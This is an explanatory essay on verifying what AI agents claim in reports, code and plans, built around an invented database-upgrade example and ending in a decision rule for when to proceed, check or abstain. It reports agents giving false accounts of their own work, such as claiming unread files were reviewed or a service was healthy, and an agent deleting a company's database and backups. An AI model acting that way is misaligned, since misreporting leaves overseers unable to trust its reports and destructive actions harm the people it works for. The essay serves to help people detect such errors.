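# Checking what AI agents claim before acting on it: research reports, code and engineering plans

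## What agents claim and how the claims go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, a file system or a command line. Companies and researchers use agents to write research reports, change software and draft engineering plans, and people or other agents then act on the results. Most of what an agent delivers consists of claims, which are single statements that someone could find true, false or unsupported. A check is any procedure, carried out by ordinary code, a model or a person, that returns evidence on whether a claim holds. Checks take time and can be wrong themselves, and nobody can check everything an agent writes. The problem is to find the claims that would do harm if they were wrong, and to test them in a way that would reveal the error before anyone acts on them.

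*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. The model produces only text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into a search or a command, runs it, and returns the outcome to the model as new text. The trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls and their results. If an agent writes that it opened a file, the trace will contain the call that opened it and the contents that came back only if the agent actually did so.

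An agent's harness runs many commands as soon as the model has written them and asks a person's permission for others. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does suggest that a prompt alone gives little protection. On longer jobs the person never sees the individual commands and relies on a final report to decide whether to merge the code, publish the finding or run the upgrade. Another agent may read the same report a day later and treat it as an accurate account of the project's state.

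### Fluent text and true text

Readers tend to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. This was somewhat reasonable with human authors, since a clear and detailed report took effort, and people who had done the work found it easier to write. But a language model can produce equally smooth prose whether or not any work was done. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, describes AI results as "plausible by construction, though not always correct". In scientific writing, the old link between prose and quality already no longer holds. Using data that include 2.1 million preprints, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* that the use of language models had reversed the relation between complex writing and good papers.

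Readers don't seem to correct for this. In the experiment behind *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), participants gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference well within chance. More detail may make matters worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised confidence in a model's answers without helping participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Agents' reports are full of details, such as file counts and test totals, that look the same whether the agent measured them or made them up.

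### An invented example: the database upgrade

The following case is invented. A company keeps its orders in a database that runs on version 8 of a commercial product, and it asks an agent to plan the move to version 9. The agent reads documentation, works on a copy of the system and returns a short plan that rests on five sentences:

1. "The vendor's documentation says version 9 reads version 8 files" (with a link).
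2. "I read all 40 migration scripts and all 212 tests pass."
3. "A trial on a copy ran 18% faster."
4. "I am 95% sure downtime stays under ten minutes."
5. "The old volume can then be deleted."

Migration scripts are programs that change the structure of a database. The tests run parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. The old volume is the disk that holds the version 8 data. Nothing in the plan looks odd, and an engineer in a hurry would probably approve it.

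### Four kinds of claim

The plan makes claims about the world, an artefact, the agent's own work and the future. Each kind needs different evidence to settle it.

Claims about the world concern facts outside the project, such as what a manual states or what a study found. The evidence is a source or, better, the thing the source describes. Opening the link in the sentence about the vendor's documentation shows whether the page says that version 9 reads version 8 files. Even if it does, version 9 may not read this company's files, since the manual may be out of date or assume a standard configuration. A link alone doesn't establish either point. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six research agents on 100 questions chosen to provoke errors and found that they fabricated or misattributed between 22% and 32% of their claims.

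The evidence for a claim about an artefact (code, a data set, the output of an experiment) is easier to get, because anyone who has the artefact can examine it. "All 212 tests pass" and the 18% from the trial are both claims of this kind. A common error is to cite genuine evidence that belongs to something else. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, when the healthy result came from the version before the fix. A measured finding may also rest on a weak baseline, or on one result picked from many attempts, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the agent ran the trial six times and reported the best run, the 18% is a poor guide to what the company will get, even though that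 run did produce it.

Claims about what the agent itself did need to be checked separately, against the trace. The 40 migration scripts might all be sound even though the agent opened only twelve of them, so testing the scripts can't show whether the agent read them. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, distinguishes false claims that the task is complete from claims to have performed an action that isn't in the trace. Such claims are common enough to plan for. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents left files unread in the review tasks of OverclaimBench, 80% of their final responses claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap.

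No evidence can settle a claim about the future on the day the agent makes it, but a reader can look at a rehearsal on realistic data and at how often the agent's earlier forecasts came true. Even the outcome is weak evidence about a single stated probability. A fair 95% forecast fails one time in twenty, so an outage of fourteen minutes wouldn't show that the agent was overconfident. "The old volume can then be deleted" contains a forecast that nobody will need that data again and an artefact claim about what the volume holds, though it reads like an instruction. The deletion is also the one step in the plan that the company may be unable to undo. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database and its backups to a single command from a coding agent, as Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

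Sorting the claims helps because readers easily take evidence for one claim as support for the one next to it. Sentence 2 uses "and" to join a claim about what the agent read to a claim about the code. Someone who reruns the tests and sees 212 passes will be inclined to believe the part about the 40 scripts too, though the tests have no bearing on it. Developers encounter errors in both kinds of claim. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against a coding agent. The agent gave a false account of its own work in 23% of them and misdiagnosed the project in 12%.

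### Mistakes, unsupported statements and misreports

Two false sentences can call for quite different responses, depending on how each relates to the evidence the agent had.

An honest mistake is a false claim that the agent's evidence supported. Suppose the vendor's page does say that version 9 reads version 8 files, but the page is wrong and the agent repeats the error. Reading the trace won't reveal the mistake, because everything in it is consistent with the claim. Somebody has to test the claim by opening a version 8 file in version 9.

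An unsupported statement goes beyond the evidence, though it may still be true, as Yang and colleagues point out. In one of their cases, an agent ran a linter (a program that checks code for errors and bad style), kept only an output line showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." That line showed that the linter had run, but not that it had found nothing, and a later check turned up a formatting error. The remedy is to get the missing evidence, here the full output, or to limit the claim to what the available evidence shows.

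A misreport is a claim that the trace contradicts. If an agent writes in its plan that it read all 40 scripts, but the trace shows that it opened 31, the reader knows the claim is false without checking the scripts. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming similarly, as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. "Hallucination" is a broader term, which people usually judge against the input or general knowledge. Identifying a misreport doesn't require guessing the agent's intent, and it doesn't show whether the delivered work is good.

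Leaving intent out seems right for this purpose, because a trace doesn't show it and an engineer about to run an upgrade doesn't need to know it. The resulting category is rather coarse, since it groups an agent that misread a line of output with one that invented a result. To find the origin of a failure, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between fabricating something the agent never observed, misreading something it did observe, and making a bad decision on adequate information. The distinction between fabricating and misreading matters to someone repairing the agent, but either error is reason enough not to rely on sentence 2.

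### How an early error spreads

Agents build on their own earlier conclusions. An assumption the model writes down at step 3 becomes part of its input for step 4, often with nothing to mark it as a guess. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls the resulting failure "history error accumulation". The agent reuses a wrong table, a wrong hypothesis or a faulty edit in later steps as if it were correct, and the final product can be wrong even when it is consistent throughout.

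*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a run in which an agent missed an early error while building a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. No error message appeared, so an observer at step 15 would have thought the agent was making good progress. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to record the finished work with the version-control program git and git reported that there was no repository there.

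The long delay is typical. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs and found that the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and its first visible sign at a median of about step 16. The most common cause was a false premise, an assumption about the task or the system that the agent never verified. The runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates for current agents may well be lower.

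Agents often already have the evidence they need to notice an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. In most of those runs, no agent acted on it. The 72% is a rough figure because a language model did the labelling and most of its labels were not compared with a human's. It also covers only failed runs. Zhan and colleagues counted every planned step of five research agents and judged that fewer than 2% rested on an earlier false claim. The two results are compatible because few steps inherit an error, but most failed runs include at least one step that did.

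Suppose that version 9 in the upgrade plan can read version 8 files only after a conversion has rewritten them, and that the agent missed the line saying so. It makes its trial copy by exporting the data and loading it into a fresh version 9 system, so the trial never touches a version 8 file. The trial does run 18% faster. But the agent also bases its downtime estimate on the trial, so the estimate leaves out a conversion that could take hours on the full data. Its advice to delete the old volume assumes that the new system has taken over the data by then. A reviewer who looked only for contradictions among sentences 3, 4 and 5 would find none. The error is in sentence 1, and acting on sentence 5 would do the most damage.

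### What a check gets wrong: one hundred claims

A check can fail by passing a wrong claim (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a correct one (a false alarm). How much either error matters depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are wrong before any are checked.

The table applies a real check to 100 claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to compare an agent's report with its trace, and they tested it on 2,356 claims. The detector caught 87% of the wrong claims, which included unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones. It rejected about 2% of the right claims, and 91% of its rejections were correct. These figures imply that about 21 in 100 of the tested claims were wrong.

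| | Check rejects the claim | Check passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | 18 | 3 (false acceptances) | 21 (the base rate) |
| Claim is right | 2 (false alarms) | 77 | 79 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The check accepted 3 of the 21 wrong claims, or 14%, which describes how good the check is. Those 3 are about 4% of the 80 claims that passed, and this second figure is the one that matters to someone about to act on such a claim. It depends on the share of all claims that are wrong, even when the check stays the same. If half were wrong, about 12% of the claims that passed would be wrong. If only 2% were wrong, about 0.3% of the claims that passed would be wrong, but more than half of the alarms would be false, and people would likely begin to ignore them. Ordinary use would also be less clear-cut than the table suggests, because Yang and colleagues left out claims that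 the records couldn't settle.

The base rate is an average, and some reports contain more wrong claims than others. The tested reports held about six claims each, and 21 in 100 claims were wrong. If the errors were distributed at random, roughly three reports in four would contain at least one. Yang and colleagues found one or more in only 37% of reports, so the wrong claims must be concentrated in some of them. If the trace shows that the agent opened 31 scripts when it reported 40, the other four sentences of the upgrade plan therefore deserve a closer check than they would otherwise.

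## Listing the claims that a report or plan depends on

An agent's report or plan is awkward to check as prose, because one sentence may hold several claims and the most important claim may be unstated. It helps to first list the claims so that each can be tested separately, along with its conditions and any evidence the agent offered. For a plan, the list also has to include what must be true for each action to go well, whether or not the agent wrote it down.

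### Splitting sentences without losing their conditions

The method comes from research on scoring the accuracy of language models. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which breaks a text into "atomic facts" (short sentences that each convey one piece of information) and calculates the share that reference sources support. They tested it on biographies, where many sentences can be split without changing their meaning.

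Sentences in reports often include conditions that can be lost when the sentence is split into separate claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, a 2024 tool, splits this into several claims, one of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million. A checker who looks up that claim in a source that counts the overseas departments will find a larger number and mark a true statement as false. Losing a condition can also make a false claim look true, as when the agent in the upgrade example left out the conversion.

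No single method has replaced FActScore. VeriScore (2024) keeps dates and other conditions inside the claim, so one wrong year makes the whole sentence count as wrong. TriQua separates the conditions from the core statement, so the sentence about France counts as three units and a wrong year makes only one of them wrong. Liu and colleagues compared each tool's accuracy scores with those of human annotators on 157 biographies, using a scale from 0 to 1. With their main model, TriQua's scores differed from the annotators' by 0.082 on average and VeriScore's by 0.090, a small improvement for TriQua.

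Splitting claims can also make judgments worse. When Liu and colleagues supplied the relevant evidence, models judged short claims best without splitting them, partly because one wrongly rejected piece fails the whole claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in long research reports by checking whole sentences in the context of the full report. It seems best to split a sentence only when its parts need different evidence. One lookup can settle the sentence about France, but checking "I read all 40 migration scripts and all 212 tests pass" requires both the trace and a test run.

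A workable procedure for each sentence is:

1. Copy it word for word. A model that tidies the wording may correct an error before anyone checks it, so the prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the model to copy even claims that look implausible or contradictory.
2. Split it where the parts need different evidence.
3. Make each claim understandable on its own by spelling out what words like "it" refer to, and keep every date, unit, denominator and condition.
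4. Attach the evidence the agent offered for that claim, and leave the space empty if it offered none.

These steps largely match the criteria that fact-checking experts validated for *NewsBench* (2026). Those criteria require each claim to stand alone, be specific enough to check, make a single assertion and keep the meaning of the original.

Models can do most of the work of listing claims, and they are more likely to miss a claim than to distort one. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors examined 410 claims that a model had extracted. One misstated the original and 13 made no sense without their context. *Peerify* (2026) compared models that extract claims from peer reviews, and the weaker one did worse mostly because it left claims out. A person reviewing a model's list should therefore reread the original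 for missing claims before editing the entries.

### Recording the claims

Each figure on the list needs its context and source. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model record each figure's period, unit, scale and entity, along with a verbatim quote from the source. Ordinary code then discards any quote that isn't in the source or doesn't contain the number. They designed this method after examining 190 wrong answers from financial agents. A model sorted the errors by cause and attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two to arithmetic and similar accounting slips. Nobody checked the model's labels, but with so large a difference, redoing the sums would probably have caught few of the errors. For example, redoing the sums would not have revealed that one agent had compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024.

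The record should also show how much of a claim its evidence covers. *CompareDR* (2026) counts a source that supports only one component of a claim as partial support, and doesn't treat failure to obtain a source as evidence against the claim. The upgrade plan produces this list:

| Claim | Conditions the plan leaves open | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| The documentation says version 9 reads version 8 files | With or without a conversion? With which settings? | A link |
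| The agent read all 40 migration scripts | In full, or only the first lines? | None |
| All 212 tests pass | On version 8 or version 9? | None |
| A trial on a copy ran 18% faster | What kind of copy? How many runs? | None |
| Downtime stays under ten minutes (95% sure) | On the full data? | None |
| The old volume can then be deleted | How long after the move? | None |

### Working back from an action to its premises

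The upgrade could go wrong even if every claim in that table is true, because its actions also depend on things the agent never wrote down. A reviewer can find these by starting from an action and asking what it needs. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action's premises as the statements about the world that must hold for the action to be executable, to have the right parameters and to be permitted. For deleting the old volume, the premises are that the volume can be deleted, that the command names the right volume, and that the company's rules allow the deletion.

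Wang and colleagues study facts that agents remember between sessions, but their three nested classes also work for claims in a plan:

- A claim is **relevant** if its subject is related to the task.
- It is **action-supporting** if one of the action's premises rests on it.
- It is **critical** if an error in it would materially change the loss from carrying out the action.

Whether a claim is critical depends on both the claim and the action that relies on it. In one example, an agent has a shipping address in memory from sixty days ago. It can reasonably send routine printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

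Wang and colleagues identify critical premises by running the action in a simulator, making one premise false at a time and checking whether the outcome changes. If no single change affects the outcome, they try pairs. A reviewer can do the same as a thought experiment, but only for premises already on the list. Wang and colleagues' extractor, which combines a language model with fixed rules about each tool, found between 92% and 96% of critical premises in unfamiliar settings. At 95%, the list for a plan with twenty critical premises would miss one on average, and no later step would recover it.

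Ordinary wording often contains unstated premises. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) notes that a phrase like "the old volume" presumes that the context identifies exactly one object. If the company has two version 8 disks, the agent may delete the wrong one. Other unstated premises are needed to get from the evidence to the conclusion. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) has a model write the one, two or three steps that would lead from a stated premise to a claim. For example, "the company's files use a standard configuration" would be one of the steps from "the documentation says version 9 reads version 8 files" to "the company can upgrade".

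The implicit assumptions in code are often design choices that nobody asked for. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) counts a choice as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it holds, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request. Across 180 short programming tasks, the code contained an average of 3.8 such assumptions in about eleven lines. A typical program for checking passwords stored them with an outdated method and kept users' sessions only in memory. Wu prompts a model to list every decision that the request didn't require and to name a realistic alternative to each. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 out of 1 for finding the right kinds of assumption, but 0.66 when it also had to identify the actual decision. The models did worse on security and data storage, where a wrong assumption can be especially damaging, though the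 test had only 13 examples of these.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose a plan depends on twenty critical premises, each 98% likely to be true and independent of the others. The chance that all of them are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A reviewer could reasonably judge each premise safe and still approve a plan with a one in three chance of failing. To raise the chance that all twenty are true to 95%, each premise would need to be about 99.7% likely.

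Independence is a strong assumption. Premises from the same manual tend to be right or wrong together, which raises the chance that all of them hold. If nothing is known about how the premises are related, that chance could be anywhere from 60% (if errors never coincide) to 98% (if they always do). The calculation is still useful because people tend to judge premises one at a time, and even in the best case, the chance that all of them hold is no higher than the chance that a single one does.

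A backup lowers the risk. Suppose the company permanently loses orders only if the new system lacks a record and the backup also fails. If each has a 2% chance of happening and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.04%. The backup protects less when the same cause can produce both failures, as it did at PocketOS.

### Code, a model or a person

Each claim on the list then needs a type of check. Code suits claims that a fixed procedure can settle from recorded facts, such as whether logs go back 24 months. A model judge (a language model that decides whether a claim or piece of work is correct) suits claims that need interpretation, such as whether a summary is fair to its source. People should decide what the organisation wants and which losses it will accept.

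Code can check a large share of the conditions in software work. *Lean4Agent* (2026) examined 1,460 conditions in agent workflows and found that 1,302 could be checked formally or by an external tool, while 158 needed a model's judgement. But someone has to sort the conditions into these groups, and models do this unreliably. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models which of 832 conditions a fixed check could settle, and collected about 22,000 answers. Rhodes measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on obvious cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and American financial guidance.

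The models make errors in both directions. On the regulatory text, GPT-4o assigned a judge to 74% of the conditions that code could have settled. On the rules of a deployed credit agent, it assigned code to 71% of the conditions that needed judgement. All four models made this second error on the agent's rules, at rates from 29% to 71%. It is the more dangerous error because nobody is likely to recheck something that has passed a code check. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulatory text, but the answers they newly agreed on were right only 58% of the time, and always answering "code" would have scored 75%.

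Only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement, so the rates for them are rough. A model supplied the reference answers for the regulatory text, and the four models are fairly old. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later made the second error on 92% of the conditions that needed judgement, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

It therefore seems wise for a person to sort each type of claim once and write the result down as a rule. FinVerify does this, using fixed rules rather than the model to choose which checks apply. Some claims need to be split again at this stage. If a firm must disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three business days, code can compare the dates, but a person has to judge what is material. A code check should also read only records that the agent can't write. One rule in Rhodes's study forbids an agent to mark consent as logged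 unless the customer has explicitly consented. The agent fills in the consent field, so looking it up would only repeat what the agent said.

For the deletion of the old volume, the result might look like this:

| Claim | In the plan? | Class | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command names the right disk | No | Critical | Code looks up the disk's identifier |
| Version 9 holds every record from the old volume | No | Critical | Code compares the records |
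| A separate backup works | No | Critical if version 9 lacks a record | An engineer restores it |
| Nobody will need to go back to version 8 | Implied | Critical | The owner of the order data decides |
| Record-keeping rules allow the deletion | No | Critical | A model judge finds the passages, and a lawyer decides |
| The disk is detached from the running system | No | Action-supporting (if not, the command fails harmlessly) | None |
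| The trial ran 18% faster | Yes | Relevant | None for this action |

The plan states only one of these claims outright, and the deletion doesn't depend on it. How much effort to put into checking the critical claims is a separate decision, which depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm an error would do.

### What reading a plan cannot settle

Reading alone cannot establish whether a step is feasible, how long it will take or whether an idea will work. The best evidence on how much readers miss comes from a study of research ideas.

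In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out and write up as a short paper. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. In an earlier study, experts had scored the same ideas as written proposals.

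Before execution, the AI's ideas scored higher than the human ones. After execution, their effectiveness score fell from 6.0 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. Overall scores fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI's ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ones. The human ideas now scored higher, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The larger drop in the AI's scores is much less likely to be due to chance. Stricter reviewing in the second round can't easily explain it either, since the human ideas went through the same reviews.

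Reviewers who had only the proposals often assumed that the method would work and scored the idea accordingly. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and a lack of the expected gains. Some of the AI's plans were also impractical. Six called for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the model that wrote them is now old, so the drop in scores may be a different size for current agents. The more lasting finding is probably that reviewers' scores for the proposals were, in most cases, only weakly related to the scores after execution.

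Newer models can predict experimental results to some extent. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast the effects of 288 changes to machine learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in results. Half of the changes were meant to make the program worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary work. All five models underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such forecasts can help choose which experiments to run but can't yet replace running them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) also calls forecasts of study results already useful.

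Agents seem to do worse when the forecast concerns their own work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models read the log of an engineering task they had attempted and predicted its score on hidden tests. Every model was too optimistic on average, by 13 to 40 percentage points. Agents in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) misjudged how long their tasks would take by a factor of five to ten, even when they succeeded. A database's downtime may be easier to predict than an agent's own running time, but this result gives little reason to accept "under ten minutes" without a measurement.

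### Pilots and simulated runs

Checking a plan before it runs works best when the plan is short and its possible actions are known. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), existing methods can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded settings such as customer service, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more in software engineering. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a system in which code checks each action's preconditions, inputs and permissions before it runs. Afterwards, a model compares the record of what happened with the original request.

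Asking a model whether a plan looks good is less promising so far. In a small pilot for *VReAct* (2026), a model judge rejected all five plans it received, so its verdicts couldn't help anyone choose between them. The rejections may have been justified, since only one of twelve runs that followed a plan gave a correct answer, compared with twelve of fifteen runs without one.

Running a plan in simulation provides more evidence because it produces an outcome. *PerceptTwin* (2026) rebuilds a scene in simulation and runs the plan there. Fixed rules report any action whose preconditions fail, and a model judge compares the scene before and after, because an action can run without error and still have the wrong effect. In *As Expected?* (2026), a model therefore writes down what an action should change, compares that with what it observes afterwards, and stops if the two don't match.

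For some research ideas, the experiment itself can serve as the pilot. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns ideas into code and runs them. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got valid results from 84% of its own ideas, while GPT-5 got them from only 42% of Sonnet's ideas. A pilot may therefore fail because of poor execution, even if the idea is good.

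A pilot should include whatever the prediction depends on. In the upgrade example, the agent never opened a version 8 file during its trial. A better pilot would copy part of the version 8 database in its original format, open it in version 9 and time the process. The engineer should write down the expected result before running the pilot, so that a different result is hard to dismiss.

Suppose this pilot converts 5% of the data in six minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the data, the full conversion will take two hours, well over the ten-minute limit that the pilot met. That proportional growth is also an assumption, and a second run on 10% of the data would test it.

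## Deciding which claims to check and how thoroughly

A list of critical claims is often too long to check in full, and some checks cost more than the errors they might catch. The simplest case is a perfect check, one that always gives the right verdict. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and c the cost of the check, including the reviewer's time. Someone who acts without checking loses p × L on average. A perfect check prevents that loss, so it is worth running when

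p × L > c

In the upgrade example, suppose an unnoticed test failure would cost the company $2,000 in repairs. Rerunning the 212 tests costs perhaps $1 in computing, so it is worth doing even if the chance of a failure is one in a thousand. Having an engineer do a trial restore of the backup might cost $400. If losing the orders would cost $200,000, the trial is worth doing once the chance of needing the backup and finding it broken exceeds 0.2%.

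The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming gave the same rule for factory parts in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). If inspecting a part costs k1 and letting a bad one through costs k2, the factory should inspect every part when the share of bad parts is above k1/k2, and none when it is below. Inspecting half the parts costs the average of inspecting all and inspecting none, so it is never cheaper than the better of those two options.

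One assumption behind Deming's rule, according to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, is that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, so a bad part leads to a repair and never reaches a customer. An agent's claims often get no such final test, so a wrong claim can cause a loss much larger than the cost of a repair. The rule also uses one average defect rate for all the parts. Claims differ more in how likely they are to be wrong, so it makes more sense to apply the rule separately to groups of similar claims, such as all the figures in a report.

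### Checks that cannot change the decision

In 1966, the decision theorist Ronald Howard asked more generally what information is worth to someone making a choice. In his example, retold on cur.at, a construction company is bidding for a government contract and has to work out a fair price for a spy's report. The value of information is how much having it before deciding is expected to improve the outcome. If the company would make the same bid whatever the spy reported, the report is worth nothing to it.

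Checking a claim is useful for a decision only if the result could change that decision. Suppose a company has to leave version 8 of a program because the vendor is ending support. It will upgrade whether or not version 9 is 18% faster, so checking that figure has no value for this decision, even if the figure is doubtful and easy to test.

The benefit of a check comes entirely from the cases in which its result leads someone to change the planned action. Wang and colleagues, whose classes of claim appeared in the previous section, prove that scoring a check by how much it will lower the risk of that action doesn't work. Suppose the expected loss from going ahead is $100. A favourable result would lower that estimate and an unfavourable one would raise it, but the average of the two new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still $100. If the action is fixed, every check therefore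 has an expected benefit of zero, and a planner that used this score would never check anything.

### Proceed, check or abstain

Real checks produce false acceptances and false alarms. There is also the option to abstain, which means not carrying out the action and accepting the cost of that, such as a delayed upgrade or another month's rent for the old disk. Let d be the cost of abstaining and r the reliability of the check, which is the probability that it gives the right verdict. For simplicity, r is the same for right and wrong claims. The expected costs are then:

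- Proceed without checking: pL
- Abstain without checking: d
- Check, then proceed if the check confirms the claim and abstain if it rejects it: c + p(1 − r)L + [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]d

The middle term of the last formula is the loss from wrong claims that pass the check. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the check rejects the claim, rightly or wrongly.

If a claim has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, a check with a reliability of 0.9 passes a wrong claim with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. It rejects the claim with probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, which counts both wrong claims it catches and correct claims it rejects by mistake. If the check costs $5, abstaining after a rejection costs $50 and acting on a wrong claim costs L dollars, the expected cost of checking is 5 + 0.01L + 0.18 × 50, or 14 + 0.01L dollars.

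| Loss if the claim is wrong | Proceed | Check | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 50 | Proceed |
| 1,000 | 100 | 24 | 50 | Check |
| 3,000 | 300 | 44 | 50 | Check |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 114 | 50 | Abstain |

Proceeding and checking cost the same when 0.1L = 14 + 0.01L, which gives a loss of about 156. Checking and abstaining cost the same when 14 + 0.01L = 50, which gives a loss of 3,600. So the best choice is to proceed when the loss is below 156, check when it is between 156 and 3,600, and abstain when it is higher. Wang and colleagues prove that this order holds in general for a single check of this kind, although the range where checking is best disappears if the check is too expensive.

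The lower limit is higher than the simple rule implies. With p = 0.1 and c = 5, the simple rule makes checking worthwhile from a loss of 50. But whoever finds an error then has to abstain, which loses 50, so even a perfect check would be worthwhile only above a loss of 100. False alarms and missed errors raise the limit to 156.

Above the upper limit, the stakes are too high for this check to be worthwhile, even though people tend to think that higher stakes always call for more checking. When the check confirms a claim, the probability of error falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If acting on a wrong claim would lose 10,000, the expected loss is still 122, which is more than the cost of abstaining. Abstaining is therefore better whatever the verdict, so the check can't change the decision and the 5 spent on it is wasted.

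Deleting the old volume is probably a case of this kind. If keeping the disk for another month costs $50 and losing the orders would cost $200,000, a comparison of the records that is only 90% reliable can't justify the deletion. The company should keep the disk until it has better evidence or has reduced the potential loss, for example with a separate backup that someone has successfully restored.

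A more reliable check can provide better evidence. Increasing reliability from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the upper limit from 3,600 to 39,600 but reduces the lower limit only from 156 to 105. A perfect check at the same price has no upper limit. Reliability therefore matters most for the largest losses.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) gives a rule for when to use a more thorough check. The check's extra cost should be no more than the loss from an error, multiplied by the probability of error and the additional share of errors the check catches. If the loss is 1,000 and the probability of error is 0.1, raising the share caught from 90% to 99% justifies an extra cost of up to 9. If the loss is 200, the limit is 1.8. Anand and Singh also reduce the benefit by the chance that the next step introduces a new error, since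 a check on that step's input can't catch it. The paper relies on a mathematical model and simulations, so it supports the logic of the rule but doesn't provide error rates for real agents.

Running two checks is another way to get better evidence. At a loss of 5,000, one check from the example isn't worth running. But if a second check, equally good and independent of the first, follows whenever the first confirms the claim, the expected cost of the pair is about 28, compared with 50 for abstaining. It stays below 50 up to a loss of 27,400. A planner that considers only one check at a time would overlook this option. The gain shrinks if the two checks tend to miss the same errors.

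### Results in simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a system that applies this reasoning before an agent acts. For each action that would change something, it lists the action's premises, estimates the probability that each is wrong and calculates which available check is worth most. After each result, it decides again whether to run another check, proceed or abstain. If a check shows that a premise is probably false, the system returns the action to the agent, which can propose a different one.

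The researchers tested AMV-Guard in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change device settings. The agents relied on facts they had stored earlier, and in most cases the researchers had secretly changed the environment since then. They ran each of the 640 test cases three times, with different random check results. They excluded 40 cases from the main safety measures because the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong action from the start.

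In the table below, the harmful rate is the share of cases in which the agent's original action went ahead and did harm. Safe recall is the share of harmless original actions that the policy allowed. Coverage is the share of cases in which an approved action went ahead, whether original or revised. Cost is the average total price of the checks per case, with a typical check priced at 1.

| Policy | Harmful rate | Safe recall | Coverage | Cost of checks |
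|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.67% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 100% | 62.67% | 1.976 |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 100% | 38.83% | 1.843 |
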